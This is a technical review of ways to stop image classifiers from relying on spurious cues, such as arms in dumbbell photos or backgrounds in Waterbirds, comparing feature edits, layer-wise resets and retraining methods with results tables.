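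The rule would probably misclassify the arms in dumbbell photographs. If arms appear in 90 of every 100 of these photographs, the arm feature has a high connection weight and is often active with the dumbbell feature, so the table classifies it as real evidence. Chen and colleagues count co-occurrence in pictures from ImageNet and two other collections, which helps only if those collections include pictures of dumbbells without arms. The method seems better suited to rare cues such as the bird feeder.

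To repair a Waterbirds classifier that used CLIP's final activations, they made one list of the transcoder features that mattered for training pictures with water backgrounds and another for those with land backgrounds. They assumed that features on both lists describe birds, and they set every feature on only one list to its average activation.

| Edit | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
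| None | 98% | 48% |
| Random active features | 100% | 22% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 99% | 53% |
| BatchTopK autoencoder features | 97% | 56% |
| SpLiCE | 97% | 60% |
| Transcoder features | 95% | 71% |

The transcoder edit raised accuracy on waterbirds by 23 percentage points and lowered it on landbirds by three. The random edit removed the same number of features and made accuracy on waterbirds much worse, so removing arbitrary active features doesn't help.

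But Chen and colleagues report only these two groups, both on land. An edit that made the classifier predict "waterbird" more often, regardless of the picture, would also improve the right-hand column and lower the left-hand one. Accuracy on landbirds on water should rise if the classifier has stopped using the background, and fall if it merely predicts "waterbird" more often.

The two lists may also include features of the birds as well as the backgrounds. In the standard training set, 85% of pictures with water show waterbirds, and 98% of those with land show landbirds. A feature for webbed feet might therefore appear only on the water list, and the edit would remove it as background. To avoid this problem with dumbbells, the two sets of photographs used to make the lists should contain the same share of dumbbells.

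### A feature that two classes share

*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) uses dictionary features to permanently change a classifier's weights. Most of the experiments use a ResNet-18 with ten classes, though suppressing whole classes gave similar results in a vision transformer.

One feature in the ResNet responded to tower shapes, both in churches and in column-shaped petrol pumps. Strengthening it raised accuracy on petrol pumps. Weakening it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected accuracy on churches, which Flovik suggests the network can also recognise from steeples and stained glass. Weakening the feature also slightly raised accuracy on chain saws, so the network had apparently been using towers as evidence against the chain saw class.

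The pictures that activate a feature are therefore a poor guide to which classes depend on it. Someone switching off the tower feature might check churches and overlook petrol pumps. Switching off an arm feature likewise requires checking every class, including those whose photographs rarely show arms.

Flovik's edit multiplies each weight in the final layer by a factor that depends on the feature's direction d:

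new weight = old weight × max(0, 1 − α × |the direction's value for that activation|)

Here α sets the strength of the edit. In the two-neuron example, the arm direction is (1, 0), so an α of 1 changes the dumbbell weights from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8). A dumbbell on the floor then scores 1.92 instead of 3.0. Subtracting the arm feature's contribution would leave the score at 3.0, because the feature is inactive in that photograph. The permanent edit needs no autoencoder once the classifier is in use, but it weakens everything that shares the feature's neurons.

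### Dictionaries that change with the random seed

A second autoencoder trained on the same activations from different random starting values learns a different dictionary. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tests whether switching off a feature has the same effect as switching off its closest counterpart in another dictionary.

Li trained five autoencoders in each of three settings, using DINOv2 and SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. Li sampled 128 features from each autoencoder and paired each one with its counterparts in the other four. A pair passed if the changes its two features caused in the network's output differed by no more than half the size of the first change.

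| Setting | Pairs that passed, of 2,560 | Features that passed in all four other dictionaries, of 640 |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 (12%) | 50 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 (41%) | 211 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half-size dictionary | 1,790 (70%) | 368 |

No pair passed when Li shuffled the counterparts. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with the most similar directions also failed. Two features can write the same direction but respond to different parts of an image. Replacing the counterpart with a weighted mixture of the second dictionary's features raised the number of passes at that layer only from 304 to 345, so most of the failures don't come from one dictionary splitting a feature that the other keeps whole.

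A cheaper check needs only the activations at the edited layer:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine similarity of the two directions, ρ is the cosine similarity of the features' activations across image patches, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. With c = 0.95, ρ = 0.9 and r = 1, the error is 0.29, just above the limit of 0.25. This check wrongly predicted the outcome for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting.

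Li's autoencoders learned from only 4,000 images each, and Li sampled features regardless of their importance for any class. Flovik found that suppressing the main feature for a class had consistent effects across ten autoencoders. Features that matter a lot for a class may therefore be more stable than average.

A feature that does not recur when the dictionary is retrained could still produce a useful repair, since the edit only has to work in one network. But its label would be less trustworthy, and someone repeating the work might switch off something different. It is worth training two or three dictionaries before switching off an arm feature, and favoring one whose effect recurs.

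### Features tied to their context

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) examined eight features in a ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, that classifies aircraft into 70 families. Each feature had a recognizable theme, such as landing gear or cabin windows, but none corresponded to exactly one part. The 50 image patches that most activated one landing-gear feature all came from Boeing 737s, and some showed the engine area instead of the landing gear.

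Sharma tested each feature on these top 50 patches. Blurring the patch and its neighbours changed the predicted class in 22% of cases, compared with 4.5% for a random region of the same picture. Switching off the feature across the whole picture lowered the correct class's logit by only 0.098 on average and never changed the predicted class. The features were active on parts of the picture that mattered to the classification, but each feature contributed little to it.

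This seems to conflict with the freight-car experiment, where one feature per class made a large difference. One likely reason is that the circuit method picks features by their estimated effect on the class, while Sharma picked features that looked interpretable and covered a variety of parts. Sharma's autoencoder also reproduced 99.8% of the variation in the activations, so a weak sparsity penalty may have let the evidence spread over many features. In either case, as with activation swapping, it is better to rank features by their effect on the dumbbell logit, singly and in groups, than to select a feature because it clearly shows an arm. The test photographs should include arms outside gyms, in case the feature responds only to arms with weights nearby.

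### Using single neurons instead

A network's own neurons would avoid the problem of changing dictionaries because they don't depend on a second training run. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that most neurons are understandable. Cammarata attributes the confusing late neurons in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, mainly to its architecture and weak visualization tools, not to superposition. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret.

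Most of the other recent evidence comes from language models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons in MLP blocks describe a model's computations as sparsely as autoencoder features do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. But making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons.

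The number of neurons involved may also grow with the model. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, present neurons as sparse units whose behaviour one can describe and predict. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied their sparsity test to 23 open models. In the families tested, larger models needed more neurons for each token, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

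Two of the vision studies appear to favour dictionary features over neurons. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, people rated the features easier to interpret than neurons in every layer. Circuits made of features scored 94% on a measure of how well they reproduced the class score, compared with 61% for circuits made of neurons. Joseph and colleagues also got better repairs from features than from neurons.

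However, both studies worked on the residual stream, where a "neuron" is one coordinate of a vector that each layer adds to. Cammarata's argument and the language-model studies concern neurons inside MLP blocks. Each of these neurons applies a nonlinear function, which makes it more likely to respond to one particular thing. The vision results therefore don't refute the case for MLP neurons. A fair comparison would use MLP neurons and dictionary features to remove the same cue from the same vision transformer.

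In the meantime, MLP neurons take little effort to try. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain that each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, so one can switch it off by the same subtraction as a dictionary feature. They also found that single neurons steered language models about as well as trained methods. One could rank the MLP neurons by their effect on the dumbbell logit in matched photographs with and without an arm. If switching off a small group removes most of the arm's effect and leaves other classes intact, there is no need to train a dictionary.

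## Choosing the depth of the edit

Every repair described so far, except those made in the last layer, requires choosing a layer to edit. Early layers compute edges, colours and simple shapes that all classes share, so removing an arm there may also damage the outline of a dumbbell or a broom. Later layers represent whole objects, which makes an arm easier to single out, but information about the arm may already have spread into the activations for the rest of the picture, where an edit to the arm's region can't remove it.

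### Following a cue through the layers

Wang and Lu measure this spread with the activation swaps described earlier, replacing only the activations in the cue's region. They repeat the swap separately at 17 points in a ResNet-50 and 13 in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, and calculate two numbers at each point. Withdrawability is their name for the share of the cue's effect that the swap removes. Locality is the share of the difference between the two runs that is still where the cue was:

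locality = (change in activations inside the cue's region) / (change in activations everywhere)

Lock-in begins at the first layer where withdrawability is 0.2 or less and stays that low for at least the next two layers.

Here are illustrative values for a dumbbell in a hand, whose logit is 5.4 with the arm and 3.0 without it:

| Depth in the network | Locality | Logit after the swap | Withdrawability |
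|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 | 3.1 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 3.6 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 0.2 | 5.2 | 0.08 |

Halfway through the network, most of the change lies outside the arm's region, but replacing that region still removes three quarters of the arm's effect. At 80% of the network's depth, replacing it removes almost none of the effect.

Wang and Lu found the same order in real networks. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, locality usually fell well before withdrawability did. Between 86% and 93% of the image pairs locked in, at a median depth of 57% to 66%. The depth varied considerably between images.

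Some lock-in is unavoidable in a vision transformer. The network computes its answer from the whole-image token, which the swap never touches, so replacing image patches after the last layer can't change the answer. The measurements show that the cue's region loses most of its influence much earlier than that.

Replacing a random region of the same size didn't produce the same pattern, so lock-in isn't just a result of disturbing the network. Enlarging the replaced region moved lock-in to later layers but didn't eliminate it. Lock-in therefore limits what edits made within the cue's region can do. An edit that removes a direction or feature everywhere in a layer can still act on information that has spread beyond that region, as can a last-layer repair such as SpuFix.

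### Editing before and after lock-in

Because a practical repair can't rely on a matched copy of every new picture, Wang and Lu trained a small network, the reset module, to fill in the cue's region from the surrounding activations. They tried the module at every layer and compared the best layer before lock-in with the best one after it.

Editing before lock-in gave a worst-group accuracy 6.1 to 8.6 percentage points higher than editing later. Only a little over half of the layers come before lock-in, but they included the best layer to edit for 83% to 91% of images. However, Wang and Lu trained the module only at layers before each image's lock-in, which may partly explain why it did worse at later layers.

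They also tested the module at the same depth for every image. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

| Depth of the edit | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 | UrbanCars, ResNet-50 | UrbanCars, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 74.6% | 77.0% | 45.8% | 49.6% |
| 10% | 87.6% | 88.5% | 68.4% | 70.1% |
| 25% | 89.8% | 91.1% | 71.2% | 73.8% |
| 50% | 90.3% | 91.8% | 72.1% | 74.9% |
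| 67% | 89.1% | 90.7% | 70.8% | 73.9% |
| 83% | 85.7% | 87.8% | 66.5% | 69.4% |
| 92% | 81.9% | 83.6% | 61.7% | 64.8% |

Editing at any depth from 25% to 67% comes within 1.3 points of the result at halfway. Editing at 10% lowers the result by 3 to 5 points and editing at 92% lowers it by 8 to 10, so avoiding the two ends matters more than finding the exact layer. Wang and Lu attribute the weaker results at early layers to a lack of context for filling in the region, which is a different problem from damage to shared features.

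### Evidence Reset

Evidence Reset, Wang and Lu's full method, chooses a depth for each image. A second small network, the selector, takes the image and a mask of the cue and outputs either a layer to edit or no edit. If it outputs a layer, the reset module blanks the cue's region at that layer and fills it in. The classifier's weights don't change.

To train the selector, they label each image with the layer before lock-in that has the highest value of

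(1 − locality) × withdrawability

In the illustrative table, the value is 0.19 at 20% depth, 0.45 at 50% and 0.07 at 80%, so the label would be the middle layer. The reset module learns to reproduce the activations and final probabilities from the matched image and to predict the correct class.

The table shows results averaged over the two networks. The residual, explained below, is lower when the prediction is closer to the one made without the cue.

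| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, residual | UrbanCars, worst group | UrbanCars, residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.8% | 0.89 | 47.7% | 0.92 |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | 89.8% | 0.61 | 66.2% | 0.68 |
| Group DRO | 91.0% | 0.64 | 68.9% | 0.70 |
| Cue removed from the image | 85.7% | 0.36 | 63.8% | 0.41 |
| Reset at the best single depth | 91.4% | 0.27 | 73.9% | 0.30 |
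| Evidence Reset | 93.8% | 0.14 | 77.3% | 0.17 |

Most of the improvement on Waterbirds comes from resetting the background at any reasonable depth, which raises worst-group accuracy from 75.8% to 91.4%. Choosing the depth for each image adds 2.4 points on Waterbirds and 3.4 on UrbanCars. Average accuracy on both datasets stays within half a point of the unedited classifier's.

Evidence Reset needs matched images for training and a mask of the cue for every image it corrects, including new ones. Wang and Lu also chose settings by worst-group accuracy on validation images, which requires cue labels. Once trained, the method adds only 7% to 8% to the running time. DFR needs a small balanced set of labelled photographs and no masks, so a direct comparison between the two methods isn't fair.

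Errors in the mask can substantially reduce worst-group accuracy. In a test on Waterbirds, it was 85.4% with exact masks, 80.9% with masks that were 40% too large, and 70.7% when holes removed 40% of the masks' area. (Wang and Lu don't explain why the 85.4% is lower than the 93.8% in their main results.) A mask that is slightly too large is therefore safer than one with gaps, at least for a background.

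In *Efficient unsupervised shortcut learning detection and mitigation in transformers*, Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues (2025) offer an alternative that doesn't need cue labels. Their method finds and suppresses activations related to spurious cues, but it doesn't choose a separate depth for each image. They report gains in both worst-group and average accuracy on several datasets.

### Why accuracy can hide a partial repair

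Accuracy depends only on which class has the highest logit. In the first illustrative classifier, an arm without a dumbbell scores 1.4 for "dumbbell" (2.4 from the arm and −1.0 from the constant), and the highest rival scores 1.0. An edit that removes a quarter of the arm's contribution lowers the "dumbbell" score to 0.8, which corrects the false alarm. But three quarters of the arm's contribution remains, and the error would return in any such photograph where the highest rival scored 0.7.

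Wang and Lu's normalized cue residual compares whole predictions instead:

residual = D(repaired prediction, cue-free prediction) / D(original prediction, cue-free prediction)

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A residual of 0 means the repaired prediction matches the one for the image without the cue, and 1 means it is as far from it as before the edit. If "dumbbell" and the rival were the only two classes, the probability of "dumbbell" in the example would be 60% originally, 45% after the edit and 12% without the arm. The residual would be 0.53, even though the repaired answer is correct.

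For small differences, D grows with the square of the difference, so the residual can understate the share of the cue's effect that remains. A residual of 0.14 can mean that more than a third of the difference is still there.

On Waterbirds, DFR's worst-group accuracy is only four points below Evidence Reset's, but its residual is 0.61, compared with 0.14 for Evidence Reset. This fits Chew and Wang's finding that part of the cue's influence remains after last-layer retraining. But the comparison probably exaggerates the difference between the methods, because Evidence Reset trains the model directly to match the cue-free prediction, while DFR trains it only on correct labels.

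The reference images are also a problem. For Waterbirds, Wang and Lu replace the background with one of the opposite type, so the "cue-free" copy of a waterbird on water shows it on land. The original network's prediction for this copy may be wrongly biased towards "landbird". A retrained network that ignored backgrounds would correctly give a different prediction, and could get a high residual as a result.

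Wang and Lu don't explain how they computed the residual for retrained networks. By the formula, the unedited classifier should score 1, but it scores 0.89 in the main results. Removing the cue from the image should score 0 if the edited image is the reference, but it scores 0.36. The ranking may still be right, but the exact figures aren't very reliable. For a retrained dumbbell classifier, a simpler measure is how much its own logits differ between matched photographs with and without the arm.

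The residual is also useful for checking concept removal. Wang and Lu applied LEACE to the cue's region at a fixed layer, which lowered a probe's accuracy at detecting the cue from 92.4% to 50.9%, about chance. The residual, averaged over both datasets, was still 0.28, compared with 0.16 for Evidence Reset. A cue may therefore still affect the answer even when a linear probe can no longer detect it.

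### Where training puts the cue

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, study which layers learn to depend on a cue, whereas lock-in describes how a trained network processes one picture. They divide each network into six blocks and train some blocks on photographs where the cue nearly always matches the class, and the others on photographs where the cue is uninformative. They then test the whole network on photographs where the cue is uninformative.

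Suppose the early blocks learn from clean photographs and the later ones from biased photographs. If this avoids most of the extra errors that fully biased training causes, the early blocks must be where the network normally picks up the cue. The table gives the share of the extra errors avoided when the first three blocks learn from clean photographs:

| Network | Digit in the corner | Background (Waterbirds) | Gender (CelebA) |
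|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti, a vision transformer | 81% | 51% | 16% |
| ResNet-18 | 39% | 37% | 7% |
| VGG-11 | 19% | 33% | 13% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 30% | 25% | 5% |

No single block accounted for the whole effect. The small transformer picked up the digit mostly in its first half, while all four networks picked up gender mostly in their second half. A depth that works for one cue or network may therefore be wrong for another. An arm is more complex than a mark in the corner, so it probably starts to affect the class decision in the middle or later blocks, but nobody has measured this.

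The reverse experiment helps explain why last-layer retraining works as well as it does. When the first five blocks had been trained on biased photographs, training only the last layer on clean photographs avoided 67% to 88% of the extra errors from biased training. For a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, biased training raised the error rate from 2.1% to 18.2%, and a clean last layer would lower it to about 7%, with the remaining errors coming from the layers below.

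Tsoy and Konstantinov also tested whether these measurements predict which blocks to treat differently during retraining. The measurements helped predict the effect of freezing blocks or changing their learning rates, but not the effect of changing weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They left much of the variation unexplained, so they can narrow the choice of layers but can't replace testing those layers.

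### Several cues at once

Real photographs often contain more than one spurious cue. Li and colleagues give the example of ImageNet's volleyball class, which has both a typical background and objects that often appear with the ball. Their tests on UrbanCars showed that suppressing one cue often strengthens another. They propose Last Layer Ensemble, which combines several last-layer classifiers to handle multiple cues. In Wang and Lu's tests, it reached 72.1% accuracy on the worst UrbanCars group, compared with 66.2% for DFR.

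A group can get worse even if the edit leaves the other cue's weight unchanged. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, analyses a simplified linear model in which each cue adds to the score when it agrees with the class and subtracts the same amount when it doesn't. Suppose the dumbbell itself is worth 2.0 points, the arm 1.5 and a gym background 2.5. The classifier is correct when the total is positive:

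| Photograph of a dumbbell | Both cues used | Arm ignored | Both ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a hand, in a gym | 6.0 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| In a hand, in a kitchen | 1.0 | −0.5, wrong | 2.0 |
| On the floor, in a gym | 3.0 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| On the floor, in a kitchen | −2.0, wrong | −0.5, wrong | 2.0 |

Ignoring the arm creates an error on the dumbbell held in a kitchen, because the dumbbell alone doesn't outweigh the misleading background. The lowest score still rises, from −2.0 to −0.5. Alavi proves that in this model, correcting more cues never lowers worst-group accuracy, even though it can harm particular groups. Every group is correct once the object outweighs the remaining cues combined, so correcting the strongest cues first makes sense. Here, ignoring only the gym background would make all four answers correct, because the dumbbell's 2.0 points exceed the arm's 1.5.

 

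In simulations of the linear model, Alavi's rule predicted the direction of 99.4% of the changes in group accuracy. The changes are harder to predict in deep networks. *MiMu* (2025), a study of transformers with several cues, describes the interactions between cues as still unknown and suggests that a weak cue may even reduce reliance on a strong one.

Wang and Lu tested the problem on UrbanCars by resetting the background, the added object or both:

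| Cues reset | Worst-group accuracy | Background residual | Object residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Background only | 68.1% | 0.16 | 1.05 |
| Object only | 65.8% | 1.04 | 0.20 |
| Both at the same layer | 78.3% | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Background, then object | 80.1% | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Resetting one cue slightly increased the influence of the other, but worst-group accuracy still rose by about 20 points. Resetting both worked much better, especially when each could be reset at its own layer.

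All these tests require the cues to be known in advance. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that removing known cues can make a model rely more on unknown ones, which such tests wouldn't detect. Faces, sports clothes and gym equipment are obvious candidates to check after an edit meant to stop a model from using arms to recognise dumbbells.

### Depths to try for the arm

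A reasonable start is to test edits at about 25%, 50% and 67% of the network's depth. These depths correspond to the outputs of blocks 4, 8 and 11 of the 16 in a ResNet-50, and blocks 3, 6 and 8 of the 12 in ViT-B/16. One can then test the layers next to the best one. Wang and Lu found that small, localized cues were more likely to lock in very early, so if withdrawability is already low at 25%, earlier layers are worth trying.

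At each depth, it makes sense to measure:

- locality and withdrawability for matched photographs with and without the arm, using the water bottle as a control
- the arm's remaining effect on the dumbbell logit after the edit
- accuracy for dumbbells in hands, dumbbells on the floor, arms alone and photographs with neither
- accuracy on classes that may need arms or similar shapes, such as "Band Aid" and "barbell"
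- the effect of other cues, such as a face or a gym, before and after the edit

For an edit to the whole layer, such as removing a concept direction, withdrawability is only a rough guide, and the remaining effect matters more. The last layer also belongs in the comparison because editing it takes little compute and lock-in doesn't rule it out.

The mask is harder to draw for an arm than for a background. A generous mask would cover the handle and perhaps the plates, so the reset module might erase the dumbbell along with the hand. A tight mask would miss some of the fingers. Testing both on photographs of held dumbbells would show which error is worse.

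Resetting the arm's region can reduce false alarms, but it can't help the classifier recognize a dumbbell that no one is holding, because that photograph has no arm to mask. This limitation doesn't show up in Waterbirds, where every picture has a background to reset. To correct the missed dumbbell, the edit has to strengthen the evidence from the plates and handle, and the best depth is where those features respond most reliably without a hand nearby.

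## Comparing edits with retraining

The usual way to strengthen the evidence from the plates and handle is to train the classifier further. Retraining takes more computing time than most edits, but the preparation is often the bigger obstacle. It can be hard to identify the cue at fault, to find which photographs contain it and where, or to collect photographs of the object without it.

### Two ways to retrain

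Ordinary training minimises the average error over all photographs, so a group that makes up 1% of them has little influence. Group DRO minimises a weighted sum of the groups' errors instead:

loss = q₁L₁ + q₂L₂ + q₃L₃ + q₄L₄

Each L is the average error for one combination of class and cue, and the weights q add up to one. After every step, the training program multiplies each weight by exp(ηL), where η is a small constant, then rescales the weights so they still add up to one. Groups with large errors therefore count for more as training goes on.

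This can fail when a large network memorises the few photographs in a small group. Its training error on them drops to almost zero, but it would still misclassify new ones. Sagawa and colleagues use strong weight decay and early stopping to counter this.

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) creates the missing photographs. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, describe the procedure:

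1. Use a counterfactual explainer to change each training photograph as little as possible until the classifier gives a different answer.
2. Ask a teacher, either a person or a more reliable model, whether the picture now really shows the other class.
3. If it doesn't, add the picture to the training set with its original label.
4. Retrain the classifier on the larger set, and repeat if necessary.

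For example, the explainer might erase the arm from a photograph of a held dumbbell until the classifier no longer predicts "dumbbell". The teacher still labels the image "dumbbell", so the training set gains an example of a dumbbell without an arm. The explainer might also add an arm to a photograph of an empty bench, which would give the training set an image where an arm appears but no dumbbell does. CFKD can therefore address both misses and false alarms without anyone having to identify the cue first.

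How well CFKD works depends on the teacher and the explainer. On simple synthetic images, Bender and colleagues found that a human teacher improved the classifier, while a teacher that answered at random reduced its accuracy to chance. On the same images, CFKD left accuracy at 51.1% with one older explainer but raised it to 94.5% with the explainer they recommend.

| Method | Information about the cue | Images | What changes |
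|---|---|---|---|
| SpuFix | Someone who can recognise it in pictures of components | The class's training photographs | The logit |
| P-ClArC | Cue labels for a sample | Some with and some without the cue, ideally matched | Activations |
| RR-ClArC | Cue labels for a sample | The same, plus photographs for fine-tuning | Weights |
| Rewriting a layer | Its name | A few matched pairs, plus others for tuning | One layer's weights |
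| Evidence Reset | A mask for every image, including new ones | Matched images for training | Activations |
| DFR | Cue labels for a small set | Some from every group | The last layer's weights |
| Group DRO | Cue labels for all training and validation images | Some from every group | All weights |
| CFKD | None, but a teacher has to judge generated pictures | The original training images | Weights |

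### Five methods with very few exceptions

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared five of these methods when photographs that break the correlation are extremely rare. They used five datasets:

- Squares: synthetic pictures in which the class depends on the brightness of a small square, and the cue is the brightness of the background.
- Smiling: CelebA faces with a watermark, whose opacity is the cue.
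- Blond: the usual CelebA hair-colour task, with gender as the cue.
- Camelyon17: tissue with or without breast cancer, from two hospitals whose slides differ in colour.
- Follicles: microscope images of ovarian follicles at two stages of growth. The number of cell layers determines the stage, and the cue is the follicle's size.

Each of the first four datasets has two versions, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the cue matches the class in 98% of images, so each class has eight exceptions in training and two in validation. In the asymmetric version, only one class has this imbalance, and the cue is evenly split in the other. Follicles has 1,507 images in its natural proportions, with 7.8% in the rarest group.

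Delzer and Bender trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on each dataset and then tried to repair it. Each table cell gives the mean accuracy over the four groups, then the worst-group accuracy, in percent. All methods except CFKD received the true cue labels. The last row averages the nine rows above it.

| Dataset | No repair | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
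| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
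| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
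| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
| **Average** | **64.7 / 22.3** | **68.8 / 35.8** | **71.3 / 48.4** | **75.2 / 47.9** | **78.9 / 60.5** | **84.1 / 63.4** |

The three methods that use explanations of the network (P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD) generally did better than DFR and group DRO. On every dataset except asymmetric Camelyon17, one of these three had the highest mean accuracy. CFKD was the most consistent, ranking first on six datasets and second on two.

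P-ClArC was the only one of the five methods that improved both measures on every dataset. It was also the closest to a pure edit, although Delzer and Bender fine-tuned the network after removing the direction, which usually took a minute or two.

CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy on asymmetric Camelyon17 from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender couldn't find the reason, partly because it takes expert knowledge to judge whether a generated tissue image is realistic. The same problem could arise in any specialised field.

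The comparison favours CFKD in some ways. CFKD's teacher was a model trained on balanced data, which someone with a real biased dataset wouldn't have. Bender also helped invent CFKD, and its scores for the symmetric datasets and Follicles are identical to those in the 2025 paper by Bender and colleagues. The 2026 study therefore isn't an independent replication of those results.

DFR was at a disadvantage. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend using images that the network hasn't trained on, but Delzer and Bender reused training images so that every method had the same data. For most datasets, this left only 32 images. The network already classified nearly all of them correctly, so DFR had little error to learn from. On Follicles, DFR had 372 images and came within 1.2 points of CFKD. Group DRO may also have been at a disadvantage, because it started from the biased network instead of training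 a new one. The results are good evidence about repairs when a group has eight exceptions, but they don't disprove DFR's much better results with larger balanced sets.

### Finding the labels by clustering

In practice, someone has to produce the cue labels. Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with labels from SpRAy, the method that clusters heatmaps. For four of the nine datasets, including both versions of Blond, the clusters were too poor to use. Among the blond faces, the heatmaps often grouped by background colour instead of gender. The results for the other five were:

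| Dataset | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 / 5.0 | 64.2 / 49.0 | 76.1 / 39.7 | 86.8 / 75.2 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.8 / 45.2 | 76.8 / 56.0 | 76.2 / 32.2 | 90.4 / 73.8 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 54.0 / 18.8 | 59.6 / 40.8 | 64.6 / 34.6 | 57.0 / 12.6 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 77.5 / 57.5 | 77.0 / 38.6 | 76.5 / 32.2 | 75.8 / 34.7 |
| Follicles | 76.1 / 66.7 | 73.5 / 59.3 | 78.3 / 66.7 | 68.8 / 45.8 |

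Most scores fell, and RR-ClArC lost 11 to 12 points of mean accuracy on Smiling and Follicles. The labels were often wrong for the images that mattered. In one class of Smiling, SpRAy put 30 images in a group that really had ten, and only six of the 30 belonged there. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so Delzer and Bender usually outlined the clusters by hand on a two-dimensional plot. CFKD needs no labels, so its scores did not change.

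### Tuning with two exceptions

Some scores were higher with the clustered labels than with the true ones. On symmetric Squares, RR-ClArC's mean accuracy was seven points higher, even though the two sets of labels were almost identical. Delzer and Bender attribute such swings mainly to the choice of settings. If a group has two validation images, its accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

Choosing among many repairs by their scores on a few validation images can easily reward luck. Suppose a poor repair has a 40% chance of classifying each exceptional image correctly, the validation set has four of them, and all errors are independent. The chance that the repair gets all four right is 0.4⁴, or 2.6%. If someone tries 100 such repairs, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 93%.

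This happened in the study. When Delzer and Bender removed the gender direction in asymmetric Blond, the repair worked best at layer 6 on the test set but at layer 1 on the validation images. On Follicles, the P-ClArC setting they chose scored 76.6%, while an otherwise identical repair using the difference of means would have scored 81.1%. RR-ClArC is especially vulnerable because it has many settings, and small changes to them had large effects. Group DRO and DFR have few settings, so there are fewer chances to pick one that scores well by luck.

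If exceptions are scarce, it makes sense to put more of them in the validation set, try fewer settings, and favour a setting for which nearby settings also work.

### Training when there are no exceptions

DFR and group DRO can't be used if every photograph of a dumbbell in the collection also shows an arm. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) propose a method for such cases, called reliance shaping, in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. Like RR-ClArC, it penalises the network during training if the cue's direction affects the output. The team measures this effect in several ways, such as replacing a photograph's value along the direction with another photograph's value and recording how much the output changes.

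One test of the method used a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird has the expected background, so the background predicts the label as well as the bird does. The method estimated the background's direction from 64 birds, each shown on both land and water, without using class labels. Training all of DINOv2 in the ordinary way gave a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%. With the penalty at the last layer, it was between 93% and 97.7%, depending on how the effect was measured.

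The direction has to be updated during training. When Fel and colleagues kept it fixed, the network started to represent the background along a different direction, which the penalty didn't cover. Re-estimating the direction every 50 steps raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 95%.

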